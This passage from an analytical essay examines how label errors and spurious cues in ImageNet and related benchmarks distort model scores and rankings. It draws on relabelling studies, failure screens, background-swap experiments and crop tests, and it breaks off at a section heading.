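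The proof is about the best possible classifier, though, and wrong labels can still reverse the ranking of two imperfect ones. A test might contain only whippets, with a random 30% of them labelled "Italian greyhound". A model that recognises 85% of the whippets and calls the rest container ships scores 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%. A model that recognises 80% and calls the rest Italian greyhounds scores 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 62%. The second model scores higher despite recognising fewer whippets, because its wrong answers sometimes match the wrong labels.

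Unevenly spread label errors have also changed the ranking of real models on POPE, a benchmark that tests multimodal models with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. After *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the benchmark's answers and removed ambiguous questions, some models that had scored best on POPE's main measure, such as InternVL2.5-8B, fell to the bottom of the ranking.

### How often real models repeat the wrong label

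In Volkov and colleagues' tests, EVA-02 resembles Model B. It matches ImageNet's label on 90.73% of all 50,000 images, and on 91.33% of the 48,114 that contain something from the 1,000 classes. These figures imply that it also matches the label on about 1,420 (75%) of the 1,886 images that contain nothing from those classes. GPT-5.4 matches the label on 40% of those images.

None of those matches can be correct by ReImageNet's standard. EVA-02 also matches the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the images where a different class is right, bringing the total to at least 2,790 of the 6,036 mislabelled images. Its *q* is therefore at least 46%, and at least 5.6 of the 90.73 points in its score come from matching labels that ReImageNet rejects.

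Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because a classifier has to give one of the 1,000 answers, and the nearest relative is a sensible guess for an animal without a class. Some of ReImageNet's corrections are probably wrong too. But a guess of the nearest relative is scored as correct only because the same substitution appears in ImageNet's labels, and GPT-5.4, which did not learn to classify from these labels, is scored as correct in this way about half as often.

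Models also differ in how well they do on the 4,150 mislabelled images that have a right answer. These figures combine Volkov and colleagues' results for images with one label and with several:

| Model | Right when ImageNet's label is right | Right when ImageNet's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8% | 44.1% |
| SigLIP2-g | 93.6% | 40.1% |
| EffNet-L2 | 95.8% | 34.8% |
| EVA-02 | 96.8% | 33.6% |

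The better a model in this table does on the correctly labelled images, the worse it does on the mislabelled ones. However, no real model resembles Model A. Qwen3-VL, the most accurate of the ten models on the mislabelled images, gets 45% of them right, or 31% if we include the images with no right answer. Model A gets 60%, so the example is more extreme than any of these results.

### When a smaller model overtakes a larger one

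Northcutt and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2021 with 34 older classifiers. They tested them on the 1,428 images for which most workers had preferred the software's proposed label. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are a smaller and a larger version of the same design, and NASNet-large is larger still. PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that distribute trained models:

| Model | Repeats ImageNet's label | Matches the corrected label | Rank on corrected labels |
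|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% | 82.4% | 1 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 2 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 66.8% | 28 |
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 19.6% | 66.3% | 29 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 11.1% | 59.0% | 34 |

NASNet-large predicts the original labels of these images more often than any other model, and ResNet-18 predicts them least often. When the models are scored against the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranks first and NASNet-large ranks 29th.

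On the full validation set, correcting the labels left the ranking almost unchanged, because the mislabelled images make up only 2.9% of the images with a clear label. To simulate a dataset with more of them, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random and scored the models on the rest with corrected labels. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when mislabelled images reach 9% of the test set. The paper's abstract calls this an increase of "just 6%", but the increase is six percentage points, which makes the share of mislabelled images about three times what it was.

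Even 9% looks too low. If *N* is the share of mislabelled images at which the two models tie, then

$$N\,(82.4 - 73.7) = (1-N)\,\Delta$$

where Δ is ResNet-50's lead on the correctly labelled images, in points. With *N* at 9%, that lead would have to be only 0.9 points. The standard PyTorch versions score about 70% and 76% on ImageNet, so the lead is more like six points, and the tie would come at around 40%. Using the Keras version of ResNet-50, which does worse on the mislabelled images, would bring it down to about 25%. The paper's own table therefore supports a reversal, but only on a test set with far more mislabelled images than the paper claims.

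Northcutt and colleagues suggest two explanations. Smaller models may be less able to learn the pattern of errors, or researchers may have tuned the newer, larger models to score well on the faulty labels. They don't test either explanation, and model size doesn't match the results well. The two versions of ResNet-50 are the same size but score seven points apart on the corrected labels. AlexNet and two very small networks called SqueezeNet come last.

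The choice of images also favours models that give similar answers to one particular classifier. An image could enter this group only if that classifier had flagged its label as doubtful, and the corrected label was the classifier's own prediction.

ReImageNet's annotators looked at every image, so its results don't have this problem, and they suggest a different cause. Classifiers that rely on ImageNet's labels, such as EffNet-L2 and EVA-02, get about 34% or 35% of the 4,150 mislabelled images right, with little difference between stronger and weaker ones. Models that learned from captioned web images get 40% to 42% right, and multimodal language models get 44% to 45%. Training on ImageNet's labels therefore seems to matter more than model size.

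*BigO(Bench)* (2025) tests whether language models can write code with a given running time and memory use. It likewise argues that Northcutt's reversal does not apply to its own labels, because the reversal requires models that have learned the annotators' mistakes, and the models it compares never saw those labels in training.

A reversal therefore requires a model that has learned the errors and a test set with many more mislabelled images than ImageNet has. Researchers have accidentally built such test sets.

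### Keeping only the images that models get wrong

When most models score highly on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the images that current models get wrong. Guo calls this rule a failure screen. The screen keeps mislabelled images as well as hard ones, because a model can fail an image for either reason.

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's validation set in a preprint dated November 2026. Since ReImageNet covers every image, it's possible to apply any screen to the set and count the wrong labels among the images that are left. The share of wrong labels among them is

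$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where π is the share of wrong labels before the screen, *c* the share of mislabelled images that survive it, and *f* the share of all images that survive. The screen raises the share of wrong labels whenever *c* is larger than *f*.

With the strictest screen, all 66 classifiers have to miss an image. This leaves 1,833 of the 48,912 images with a clear verdict, so *f* is 3.7%. Of these, 61% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% before. Solving for *c* gives 0.61 × 0.037 / 0.111, or about 21% of the mislabelled images. Only about 1.6% of the correctly labelled images survive. The last two columns here come from the same calculation:

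| Screen | Images left | Wrong labels among them | Mislabelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48,912 | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 11,518 | 27.6% | 59% | 19% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 1,833 | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

A stricter screen removes correctly labelled images much faster than mislabelled ones. It removes mislabelled images too, because with 66 models, at least one is more likely to repeat the wrong label.

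When Guo added more models, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.34 each time the number of remaining images halved. The number halves about 2.6 times between the ResNet-50 screen and the strictest one, so the share should rise from 27.6% to about 59% (27.6% × 1.34<sup>2.6</sup>), close to the measured 61%. A curve fitted to these screens predicted the results for two other families of models to within 2.4 points on average.

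Of the images that none of the 66 models named correctly, only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object, which is what a benchmark builder would want. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so the models may only have named a different one.

A failure screen does much the same job as software for finding label errors. Guo ranked the images by the average probability the 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label, then took as many from the bottom of the ranking as the failure screen had selected. Of these images, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were also in the failure screen's selection. Northcutt and colleagues flagged such images so that people could check them, whereas a benchmark builder who skips the check uses them to grade models.

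The exact figures call for caution because the code wasn't public when the preprint appeared, and AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under Guo's direction. The result also depends on ReImageNet being right about unusual images, which are the hardest to label. But the main finding holds with other labels. With ReaL's labels, the strictest screen leaves 69% wrong labels instead of 61%. On ImageNet-V2, the test set that researchers rebuilt by following ImageNet's original steps, a separate human relabelling gives 67%. The effect is therefore more reliable than Guo's curve, which predicted only 46% for ImageNet-V2.

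### ImageNet-Hard

ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of 10,980 images drawn from several ImageNet-style datasets. It includes only images that CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops tested. Even after 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed, an estimated 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

About half of ImageNet-Hard's images come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look up their new labels. ImageNet-Hard accepts no correct answer for 32% of those with a clear verdict. One volunteer annotated 200 images from the other sources, such as sketches, without seeing any model's answers, and rejected 41% of the labels they could decide on. This second figure is much less certain, because the volunteer marked more than a quarter of the images unclear and missed 4 of 14 labels already known to be wrong.

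Correcting the labels in the ImageNet half raised the best model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3% on images that contain something from the 1,000 classes. The net change was small because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The correction turned 26% of the model's mistakes into correct answers and 13% of its correct answers into mistakes, and each change affected about nine images in a hundred. Rankings also changed little, and none of the top ten models moved more than two places.

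The wrong labels had a clearer effect on how hard the images seemed. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong and tested 36 other models on them, which averaged 22% accuracy. Both human relabellings agree that 444 of these images show only the labelled class, and the same models averaged 44% on those. The 444 images are still difficult, since the models average 79% on the full validation set, but about half of the models' errors on the 5,735 were on images with wrong labels.

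### Why ImageNet-A came out better

ImageNet-A also started from images that ResNet-50 got wrong, but these were photographs from the web rather than from ImageNet. It has 7,500 images in 200 of ImageNet's classes. Guo's volunteer judged 200 of the images and rejected 10% of the labels they could decide on, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. ImageNet's own rate is 11.1%, or 6.5% for the same 200 classes, so there is no measurable increase.

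This doesn't prove that the labels are clean. The volunteer couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 images, so the error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how we count those. Guo's two AI judges found only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer had rejected, so they were no help.

One difference Guo points to is that the classifier used to screen images for ImageNet-A could choose only among the 200 classes. If it would otherwise have called a photograph of a fox a "kit fox", and that class was not among the 200, it had to pick another class and might pick the right one. Restricting the choice removes many images without singling out the mislabelled ones. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's validation images, only 2.3% remained, and 24% of those had a wrong label, compared with the 60% the curve had predicted.

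But 24% is nearly four times the starting rate of 6.5% for those classes, so the restricted choice can't be the whole explanation. For ImageNet-A, people also selected clear photographs of single objects from the surviving images, a step that Guo's experiment left out. This selection probably removed many of the wrong labels, but nobody has measured how many.

### Other test sets built on ImageNet

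Several other benchmarks use ImageNet's classes with new pictures. Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in six of them without relabelling any images. They looked only at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different mistakes, gave the same answer.

On ImageNet itself, these shared answers are wrong 4.74% of the time by ReImageNet's labels. On ImageNet-V2, they contradict the benchmark's label 11.15% of the time. If the models are equally reliable on both datasets, the extra 6.41% must come from wrong labels in ImageNet-V2. The models agreed on 6,801 images, so that makes about 436 errors. The other estimates work the same way, using only the classes that each benchmark contains:

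| Test set | What it contains | Images | Estimated errors | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by the original steps | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | Art, toys and other renditions | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
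| CounterAnimal | Animals, some against unusual backgrounds | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the method finds no errors in images on which the two models disagree. They are lower bounds only if the models are just as reliable on the new pictures. ImageNet-A is the least likely to meet this condition, since its makers chose photographs that mislead classifiers, and two good models may well give the same wrong answer.

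They also conclude that errors spread into the derived test sets at 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's rate. This does not follow, because the 4.74% is how often the two models are wrong according to corrected labels, not how often ImageNet's original labels are wrong. For a fair comparison, they would need to check the models' shared answers against the original labels of both datasets.

The human relabelling that Guo used gives a more direct measurement for ImageNet-V2. It puts the share of wrong labels at 11.9%, almost three times the estimate in the table and about the same as in ImageNet itself.

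## Cues that predict the label without being the object

A model that answers "snorkel" for a photograph of a snorkeller may have recognised the breathing tube or relied only on the water. The answer is correct either way, so correcting the benchmark's wrong labels won't show which cue the model used.

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the recorded label in a dataset without being part of the labelled object. A model that relies on one can mislabel an image. Kisel and colleagues show a validation image that contains a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble. Of the seven models whose predictions they print, three predicted "snorkel" and three "scuba diver", presumably because something about the bubble suggested diving. Only EfficientNetV2 predicted an object that is in the image, the sunglasses.

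### When context is useful

People rely on context too. A small grey lump next to a keyboard is almost certainly a computer mouse, and it is sensible for a model to use the desk to work this out. It becomes a problem when the model relies on the desk instead of the mouse. We can test for this by showing it each without the other. The model should not answer "mouse" when it sees only the desk, and it should still recognise a mouse in plain view on a lawn. If it passes both tests, the desk is useful context.

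These tests don't work for every class. Volkov and colleagues print two photographs of white cream on someone's skin. One person has stripes on their face and is at what looks like a festival, so the cream is probably body paint. The other is on a beach in a bikini and a sun hat, so the cream is probably sunscreen. The cream could be either one in each picture, and the setting is the best evidence available. If we moved the cream from the beach to the festival, a good model *should* change its answer.

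Printed words are another hard case. In 284 of ReImageNet's single-label images, people can identify the object only by reading text. Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, gets 92% of these right, compared with 76% of all single-label images, while EfficientNetV2 does worse on them than usual. A name printed on a bottle is part of the bottle, so a model that reads it isn't relying on a spurious cue, but a website's watermark is spurious because it shows only where the photograph came from.

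### How the pipeline creates cues

One of ImageNet's classes is the tench, a freshwater fish. *SpurLens* (2025), which looks for spurious cues automatically, lists fishing rods, nets, docks and reeds among the cues for this class. These could come from the image search, since many people who photograph a tench have just caught it, and a search for the word is likely to return pictures with fishing tackle in them. ImageNet's workers then judged whether each picture contained a tench, with instructions to disregard clutter, and nobody was assigned to check whether the same clutter recurred across pictures.

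The validation images came from the same searches, so a model can gain points by looking for tackle.

Another kind of cue arises when two objects often appear together but the dataset records only one of them. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a German spiked helmet. Photographs with this label often show a military uniform as well, but photographs labelled "military uniform" seldom show a pickelhaube. Suppose each label has 50 photographs, and both objects appear in 40 of the pickelhaube photographs and two of the uniform photographs. A model that names the helmet whenever both appear would then match the label in 40 of 42 cases, or 95% of the time. The pattern comes from which search found the pictures, not from any worker's decision that the helmet mattered more than the uniform.

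### The helmet and the uniform

In 650 images, most of the workers in Tsipras and colleagues' study named something other than the ImageNet label as the main object. Models still match the ImageNet label on these images far more often than chance, which is at most half the time because each image contains at least two objects.

The disagreements often involved a distinctive object next to a more prominent one, as with the helmet and the uniform. Workers agreed that both were in the picture and tended to call the uniform the main object, but models answered "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the models must be using features that people don't find salient and that may not generalise to the real world.

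I think this result is good evidence that models learn which object ImageNet is likely to have recorded, but weaker evidence that they recognise objects badly. The helmet is in the photograph, and a model may well have detected it. The model has learned from the labels which of two correct answers is marked correct. In the equation *S* = *A* + *U* − *M*, learning this lowers *M*, the missed credit, without raising *A*. To show that models use the uniform as a substitute for the helmet, we would need photographs of bare-headed soldiers that they still label "pickelhaube".

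*Are we done with ImageNet?* has a similar test that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of the main object. It compares models with an imaginary "unbiased oracle" that knows all of an image's ReaL labels and picks one at random. For a class *c*, the oracle would match the ImageNet label with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{i \in I_c}\frac{1}{|L_i|}$$

where *I<sub>c</sub>* is the set of images with that ImageNet label and *L<sub>i</sub>* the set of correct labels for image *i*. If nothing in a picture gave away which label ImageNet had recorded, no model could do better than this. The paper looks at 253 classes in which the oracle scores below 90%, leaving out fine-grained animal classes because their labels are unreliable. Here are the five it prints, with one of the best classifiers of the time, Noisy Student, and an older one, VGG16:

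| ImageNet label | Oracle | VGG16 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 97.6% |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 93.2% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 100.0% |

The best models beat the oracle across the 253 classes. The paper infers from this that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in how the labels were made.

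Part of the models' advantage over the oracle could come from naming the most prominent object, which requires learning nothing peculiar to ImageNet. A search for "desktop computer" is likely to return pictures in which the computer is the main subject. But prominence can't explain the results on the 650 images where people thought something else was the main object, so the two tests together make a stronger case than either alone.

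Volkov and colleagues ran a version of the main-object test on newer models, using the 323 multi-label images whose dominant objects all have the same label. They counted a model as correct if it gave that label. Gemma 4 scored 82%, GPT-5.4 80%, EVA-02 74% and EfficientNetV2 63%. GPT-5.4 scored higher than EVA-02 here despite being almost 14 points behind it on ReImageNet as a whole, so it seems to be closer to people in which object it names. However, Qwen3-VL scored only 68%, and with so few images each score has a standard error of more than two points.

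### Changing the background

To find out whether models use the setting instead of the object, researchers have to change one and keep the other. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut objects out of the photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In another version, they covered the object with tiles of the surrounding background.

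Pasting leaves visible edges, which could confuse a model by themselves. The researchers controlled for this by comparing two sets of pasted images. In one, the new background came from another picture of the same class, so that a dog might move from one lawn to another. In the other, it came from a picture of any class. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
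|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The ImageNet-trained version is about 20 points less accurate on random backgrounds than on the original photographs, but only 6 of those points come from the mismatch between object and background. The rest come from cutting and pasting, or from losing the object's original background. Across the five ImageNet-trained models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the mismatch lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points. Models trained on the nine classes depended more on backgrounds, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

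Guessing would give 11% accuracy on these nine classes. Models trained only on pictures with the object removed reached 40–50%, so backgrounds clearly contain a lot of information about the label. But a model doesn't have to use that information. When the researchers trained a model on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell somewhat.

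The paper reports that for 87.5% of objects, some background could make a model name the background's class instead, but this is a worst case because the researchers searched for such backgrounds. They also report that models need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They inferred this from images that a model got right in the original but wrong after pasting, so some of those errors probably come from the pasting.

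Mismatched backgrounds also hurt better models less. The weakest ImageNet-trained model, with 67.9% top-1 accuracy, lost 13.6 points, while the strongest, with 80.0%, lost 7.8. The strongest model was also more accurate than the weakest when shown only backgrounds. More accurate models apparently extracted more information from backgrounds while relying on them less, as we would expect from sensible use of context. This counts against the idea that progress on ImageNet consisted mainly of learning to recognise backgrounds.

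### Larger and smaller mismatches

In a later experiment, *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used precise outlines to cut out objects from 918 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then used software to fill the holes in 1,137 photographs, leaving only the backgrounds. Shown these, six typical models gave the right label 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

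Some of that 13.3% probably comes from other objects, such as the keyboard that remains when someone removes a mouse from a photograph of a desk. A filled hole may also keep some trace of the shape it replaced. Neither would make the figure meaningless, since a keyboard is as much a spurious cue for "mouse" as the desk is.

Bersch and colleagues also wanted to know whether a larger mismatch does more harm. They measured how similar two classes are by looking inside ten trained classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of numbers, or weights, for each class. If *u<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>* are the lists for classes *i* and *j*, the distance between the classes is

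$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. They averaged this over the ten classifiers, after adjusting for differences in scale. Then they pasted objects onto backgrounds from classes at increasing distances.

Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most similar to the most dissimilar pairings for all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, which learned from captioned web images. The decline persisted when they controlled for the object's size and position and for the particular objects and backgrounds. It did not appear in the same form when they measured distance with WordNet, so the finding is about what looks similar to classifiers, not similarity of meaning in general. On some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, models did better as the mismatch grew.

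In one model, ViT-B/16, some of these failures seem to happen late. The model divides an image into small patches and combines them into one answer. In some of its mistakes, many patches pointed to the right object, but the final answer was something else. A simple rule that relied more on the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, which suggests that the model had sometimes detected the object but still gave the background as its answer. The researchers measured this gain on the same images they had used to develop the rule, so it may be smaller on new images.

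### Real photographs, watermarks and textures

Pasted images look artificial, and a model may not behave typically on them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) avoids this with Spurious ImageNet, a test set of real photographs that show a cue without the object. A model's score for a class is the probability that it is more confident about the class on a random photograph of the object than on a random photograph that shows only the cue. A model that ignored the cue would score 1. The cues heavily influenced every tested model that had been trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and cues found with one model also influenced others. The paper concludes that the problem lies mainly in the training set and not in any particular classifier.

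This provides the test missing from the pickelhaube example, because the object is absent and the model's answer is wrong. But the collectors looked for cues that would fool models, so we can't use it to estimate how often such cues determine a model's answer on ordinary photographs.

Watermarks are the clearest example of a cue unrelated to the object. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) reports that 15–20% of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, an older set of photographs, have a watermark, and that classifiers learned to use it. The paper recreated the problem with ImageNet pictures of horses and zebras by adding watermarks to 10% of the horse training images. In one photograph, altering just the watermark changed the model's answer from "horse" to "zebra". *Mark My Words* (2023) warns about watermarked images in ImageNet itself.

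Sometimes it's unclear whether a cue is part of the object. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) filtered images to keep only certain frequencies, which preserves some patterns of light and dark and removes the rest. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-50 could still recognise most images of some classes, including zebras and container ships, from a small part of the frequency information. A zebra's stripes belong to the zebra, so a model that relies on them isn't using a spurious cue by the definition above, although it might call a striped sofa a zebra.

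The same paper found that a shortcut can still work on a new test set. One that the model had learned for container ships also helped it with pictures of fishing vessels. A good score on new images is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts, unless someone has checked that the new images don't contain them.

Errors in the labels can also distort these tests. *Hard ImageNet* (2022) provides outlines of objects that come with strong spurious cues, but Volkov and colleagues point out that it reuses ImageNet's images and so inherits their label errors. When the labelled object isn't in a photograph, a model can match the label only by using something else, so it looks more dependent on cues than it is.

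### Do multimodal language models use the same cues?

Most of these experiments used classifiers, but *SpurLens* tested several multimodal language models from 2024 on the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. It used GPT-4 to suggest 32 possible cues for each class, then compared how well the models recognised the object in pictures with and without each cue. For American alligators, the largest gap was 24.7 points for Llama 3.2, with lily pads as the cue, and 17.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, with water. For indigo buntings, a kind of bird, the largest gaps were between 0 and 7 points.

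These models seem to use context, but the individual figures are probably too high. Each one is the largest of up to 32 gaps, calculated from groups of only 50 images. If a model recognises 90% of alligators whatever is around them, the gap between two groups of 50 has a standard error of six points. The largest of 32 such gaps could easily reach ten points by chance. A gap of 20 points or more is harder to explain that way.

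Newer models may have improved since then. I know of no comparable test of the leading multimodal models of 2026.

### Gains that shrank on the new labels

If models learn patterns produced by ImageNet's labelling procedure, some of their progress should disappear when they are scored on labels collected differently. *Are we done with ImageNet?* checked for this by ranking models by top-1 accuracy and splitting them into two halves. Each extra point of top-1 accuracy came with 0.86 points of accuracy on ReaL's labels among the weaker, mostly earlier models, but only 0.51 among the stronger ones.

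Random label errors would make *A* grow faster than *S*. If a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, each extra point of *S* would come with 1.1 points of *A*. *A* can grow more slowly than *S* only if models match more wrong labels or get better at predicting which of several correct labels ImageNet recorded.

ReaL's own mistakes could explain part of the slowdown, because a model that gives a correct answer missing from ReaL is marked wrong. This matters more for the best models, which have fewer genuine mistakes left to fix. EVA-02, for example, scores about five points lower on ReaL's labels than on the experts' labels from 2020, although the two sets don't cover the same pictures.

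The ReImageNet labels allow a rough check with newer models. On the corrected labels, EVA-02's lead over EffNet-L2 shrinks to 0.57 of its original size, close to the 0.51 from 2020. EffNet-L2's lead over EfficientNetV2 shrinks much less, from 2.75 points to 2.29, or 0.83 of its original size. The shrinkage looks real, but its size depends on which models we compare.

### Which models gain from corrected labels

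Volkov and colleagues found that the effect of correcting the labels depends on how a model learned to classify. The table covers the 48,114 images that contain something from ImageNet's classes. The last column, which I calculated from their figures, gives the gain as a share of the model's apparent mistakes on the recorded labels:

| Model | Learned to classify from | Recorded labels | Corrected labels | Gain | Share of apparent mistakes |
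|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Text and images | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL | Text and images | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.1 | 21% |
| Gemma 4 | Text and images | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.4 | 18% |
| SigLIP | Captioned web images | 84.9% | 87.9% | 3.0 | 20% |
| SigLIP2 | Captioned web images | 85.8% | 88.4% | 2.6 | 18% |
| SigLIP2-g | Captioned web images | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.3 | 17% |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet's labels | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.2 | 9% |
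| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet's labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 1.2 | 9% |
| EffNet-L2 | ImageNet's labels | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.7 | 7% |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.1 | 1% |

Multimodal language models gain 5 to 6 points, while models that use ImageNet's labels gain at most 1.2. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to supervised training. One objection is that models with lower scores can gain more because they have more wrong answers to correct.

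The last column shows that the objection is partly right. Once we allow for the number of apparent mistakes, the language models gain no more than the SigLIP models. But the models that use ImageNet's labels still gain less than half as much. Room to improve can't explain that difference, because SigLIP2-g and EfficientNetV2 start within half a point of each other and SigLIP2-g gains about twice as much.

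An earlier stage of the same project gives a more direct measurement. Kisel and colleagues report how often each model is right by the old labels, by the new ones, and by both. An answer that is right only by the old labels must repeat a label that the annotators rejected. We can therefore work out how often each model repeats a wrong label on the 2,972 images where the annotators found a different class. DINOv3 appears twice because it learned to represent images without labels, and there are two ways to turn it into a classifier. One compares an image with the names of the classes. The other finds the 11 most similar training images and uses their ImageNet labels.

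| Model | Classifies with | Score on recorded labels | Repeats the wrong label | Gives a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Class names | 76.4% | 38% | 38% |
| DINOv3 (smaller version) | Class names | 81.0% | 44% | 36% |
| SigLIP2-g | Class names | 84.1% | 48% | 34% |
| DINOv3 (larger version) | ImageNet's labels | 84.2% | 54% | 28% |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet's labels | 85.3% | 55% | 28% |
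| EffNet-L2 | ImageNet's labels | 88.2% | 58% | 29% |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet's labels | 90.1% | 61% | 28% |

SigLIP2-g and the larger DINOv3 score almost identically on ImageNet's recorded labels, so comparing them is a fair test of the premise that models learn errors from those labels. SigLIP2-g repeats 48% of the wrong labels and DINOv3 repeats 54%. This difference supports the premise, but it is only six percentage points.

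Most of the repetition must therefore have other causes. Some of the objects look alike. SigLIP2-g may also have learned the same mistakes from the web, because a page that calls a pet ferret a black-footed ferret can supply a training caption as easily as a search result. Kisel and colleagues also gave the models class names rewritten to fit ImageNet's pictures, which could help a model match a label that is wrong by the dictionary definition.

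The two versions of DINOv3 differ by ten points, but they also differ in size, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The annotators' labels aren't perfect either, and the ImageNet label may have been right on some of the images where they later changed their minds. If so, every model would seem to repeat wrong labels more often than it does.

### What tight crops measure

Another way to remove the context is to cut each object out of the photograph with a tight frame. Volkov and colleagues did this for all 96,051 boxes in ReImageNet. The crops cover a third of the original image on average. The last two columns show the change from each model's score on whole images:

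| Model | Whole images | Largest object in each image | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | −5.6 | −15.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | −6.8 | −17.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | −8.7 | −24.6 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | −9.3 | −32.3 |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | −10.8 | −33.5 |

One study concludes that supervised models lose up to 33% of their accuracy without the context of the scene, whereas multimodal language models are much more robust. The claim about supervised models overstates what a test on cropped objects can show. On whole images, a model can name any one object, but on the crops it has to name every object, including a distant wheel or a sock in the corner. When the test includes only the largest object in each image, EVA-02's accuracy drops by 10.8 points instead of 33.5.

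The crops of small objects are also blurry when enlarged, and they look unlike ImageNet's training images. *Corner Cases* (2025) finds that ImageNet favours large objects in the middle of the picture. Volkov and colleagues suggest that supervised models do badly on tight crops because they trained on full images. DINOv3's result fits this explanation, because the model classifies a crop by finding similar training images, which are whole photographs.

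The effects of size and context are hard to separate, because *Corner Cases* also finds that background cues tend to be stronger when the object is small. EVA-02 loses only 13.6 points on the expanded single-object crops, but those crops cover a different set of objects.

The claim about multimodal language models rests on Gemma 4 alone, the only one Volkov and colleagues ran on the tight crops. Gemma 4's loss on the largest objects is about half of EVA-02's but close to SigLIP2-g's, so its advantage may come more from not using ImageNet's labels than from being a language model.

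The experiment by Bersch and colleagues better shows how much context helps, because it keeps the object and replaces the scene with black, white or random noise. Their models lost about 12 to 16 points. Some of that loss comes from how strange the pictures look, since few photographs show a dog against solid black.

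## What image search and agreement filters leave out

If someone corrected every wrong label in ImageNet and added every missing one, a model's score would equal *A*, the share of images on which its first answer is really correct. But *A* would still depend on which photographs are in the dataset, and ImageNet contains only those that a search engine returned and enough workers accepted.

Imagine that a search for whippets returns equal numbers of two kinds of photograph. In the clear ones, the dog stands side-on in good light. In the awkward ones, it is asleep under a blanket or running away from the camera. A worker accepts 95% of the clear photographs and 50% of the awkward ones, and a model recognises 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the awkward ones. If the workers vote independently, the outcome depends on how much agreement the builders require:

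| Rule for accepting a photograph | Clear ones accepted | Awkward ones accepted | Clear ones as a share of the dataset | The model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 78% |
| At least five of nine workers say yes | 100% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| At least seven of nine workers say yes | 99% | 9% | 92% | 92% |

These numbers are invented. Every photograph in the example shows a whippet, so the labels are right under all three rules. Benchmark builders require agreement to keep out wrong labels, but a strict rule also excludes photographs of whippets that are hard to recognise. The model's score therefore rises by 14 points, although the model hasn't changed.

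### Rebuilding the test set

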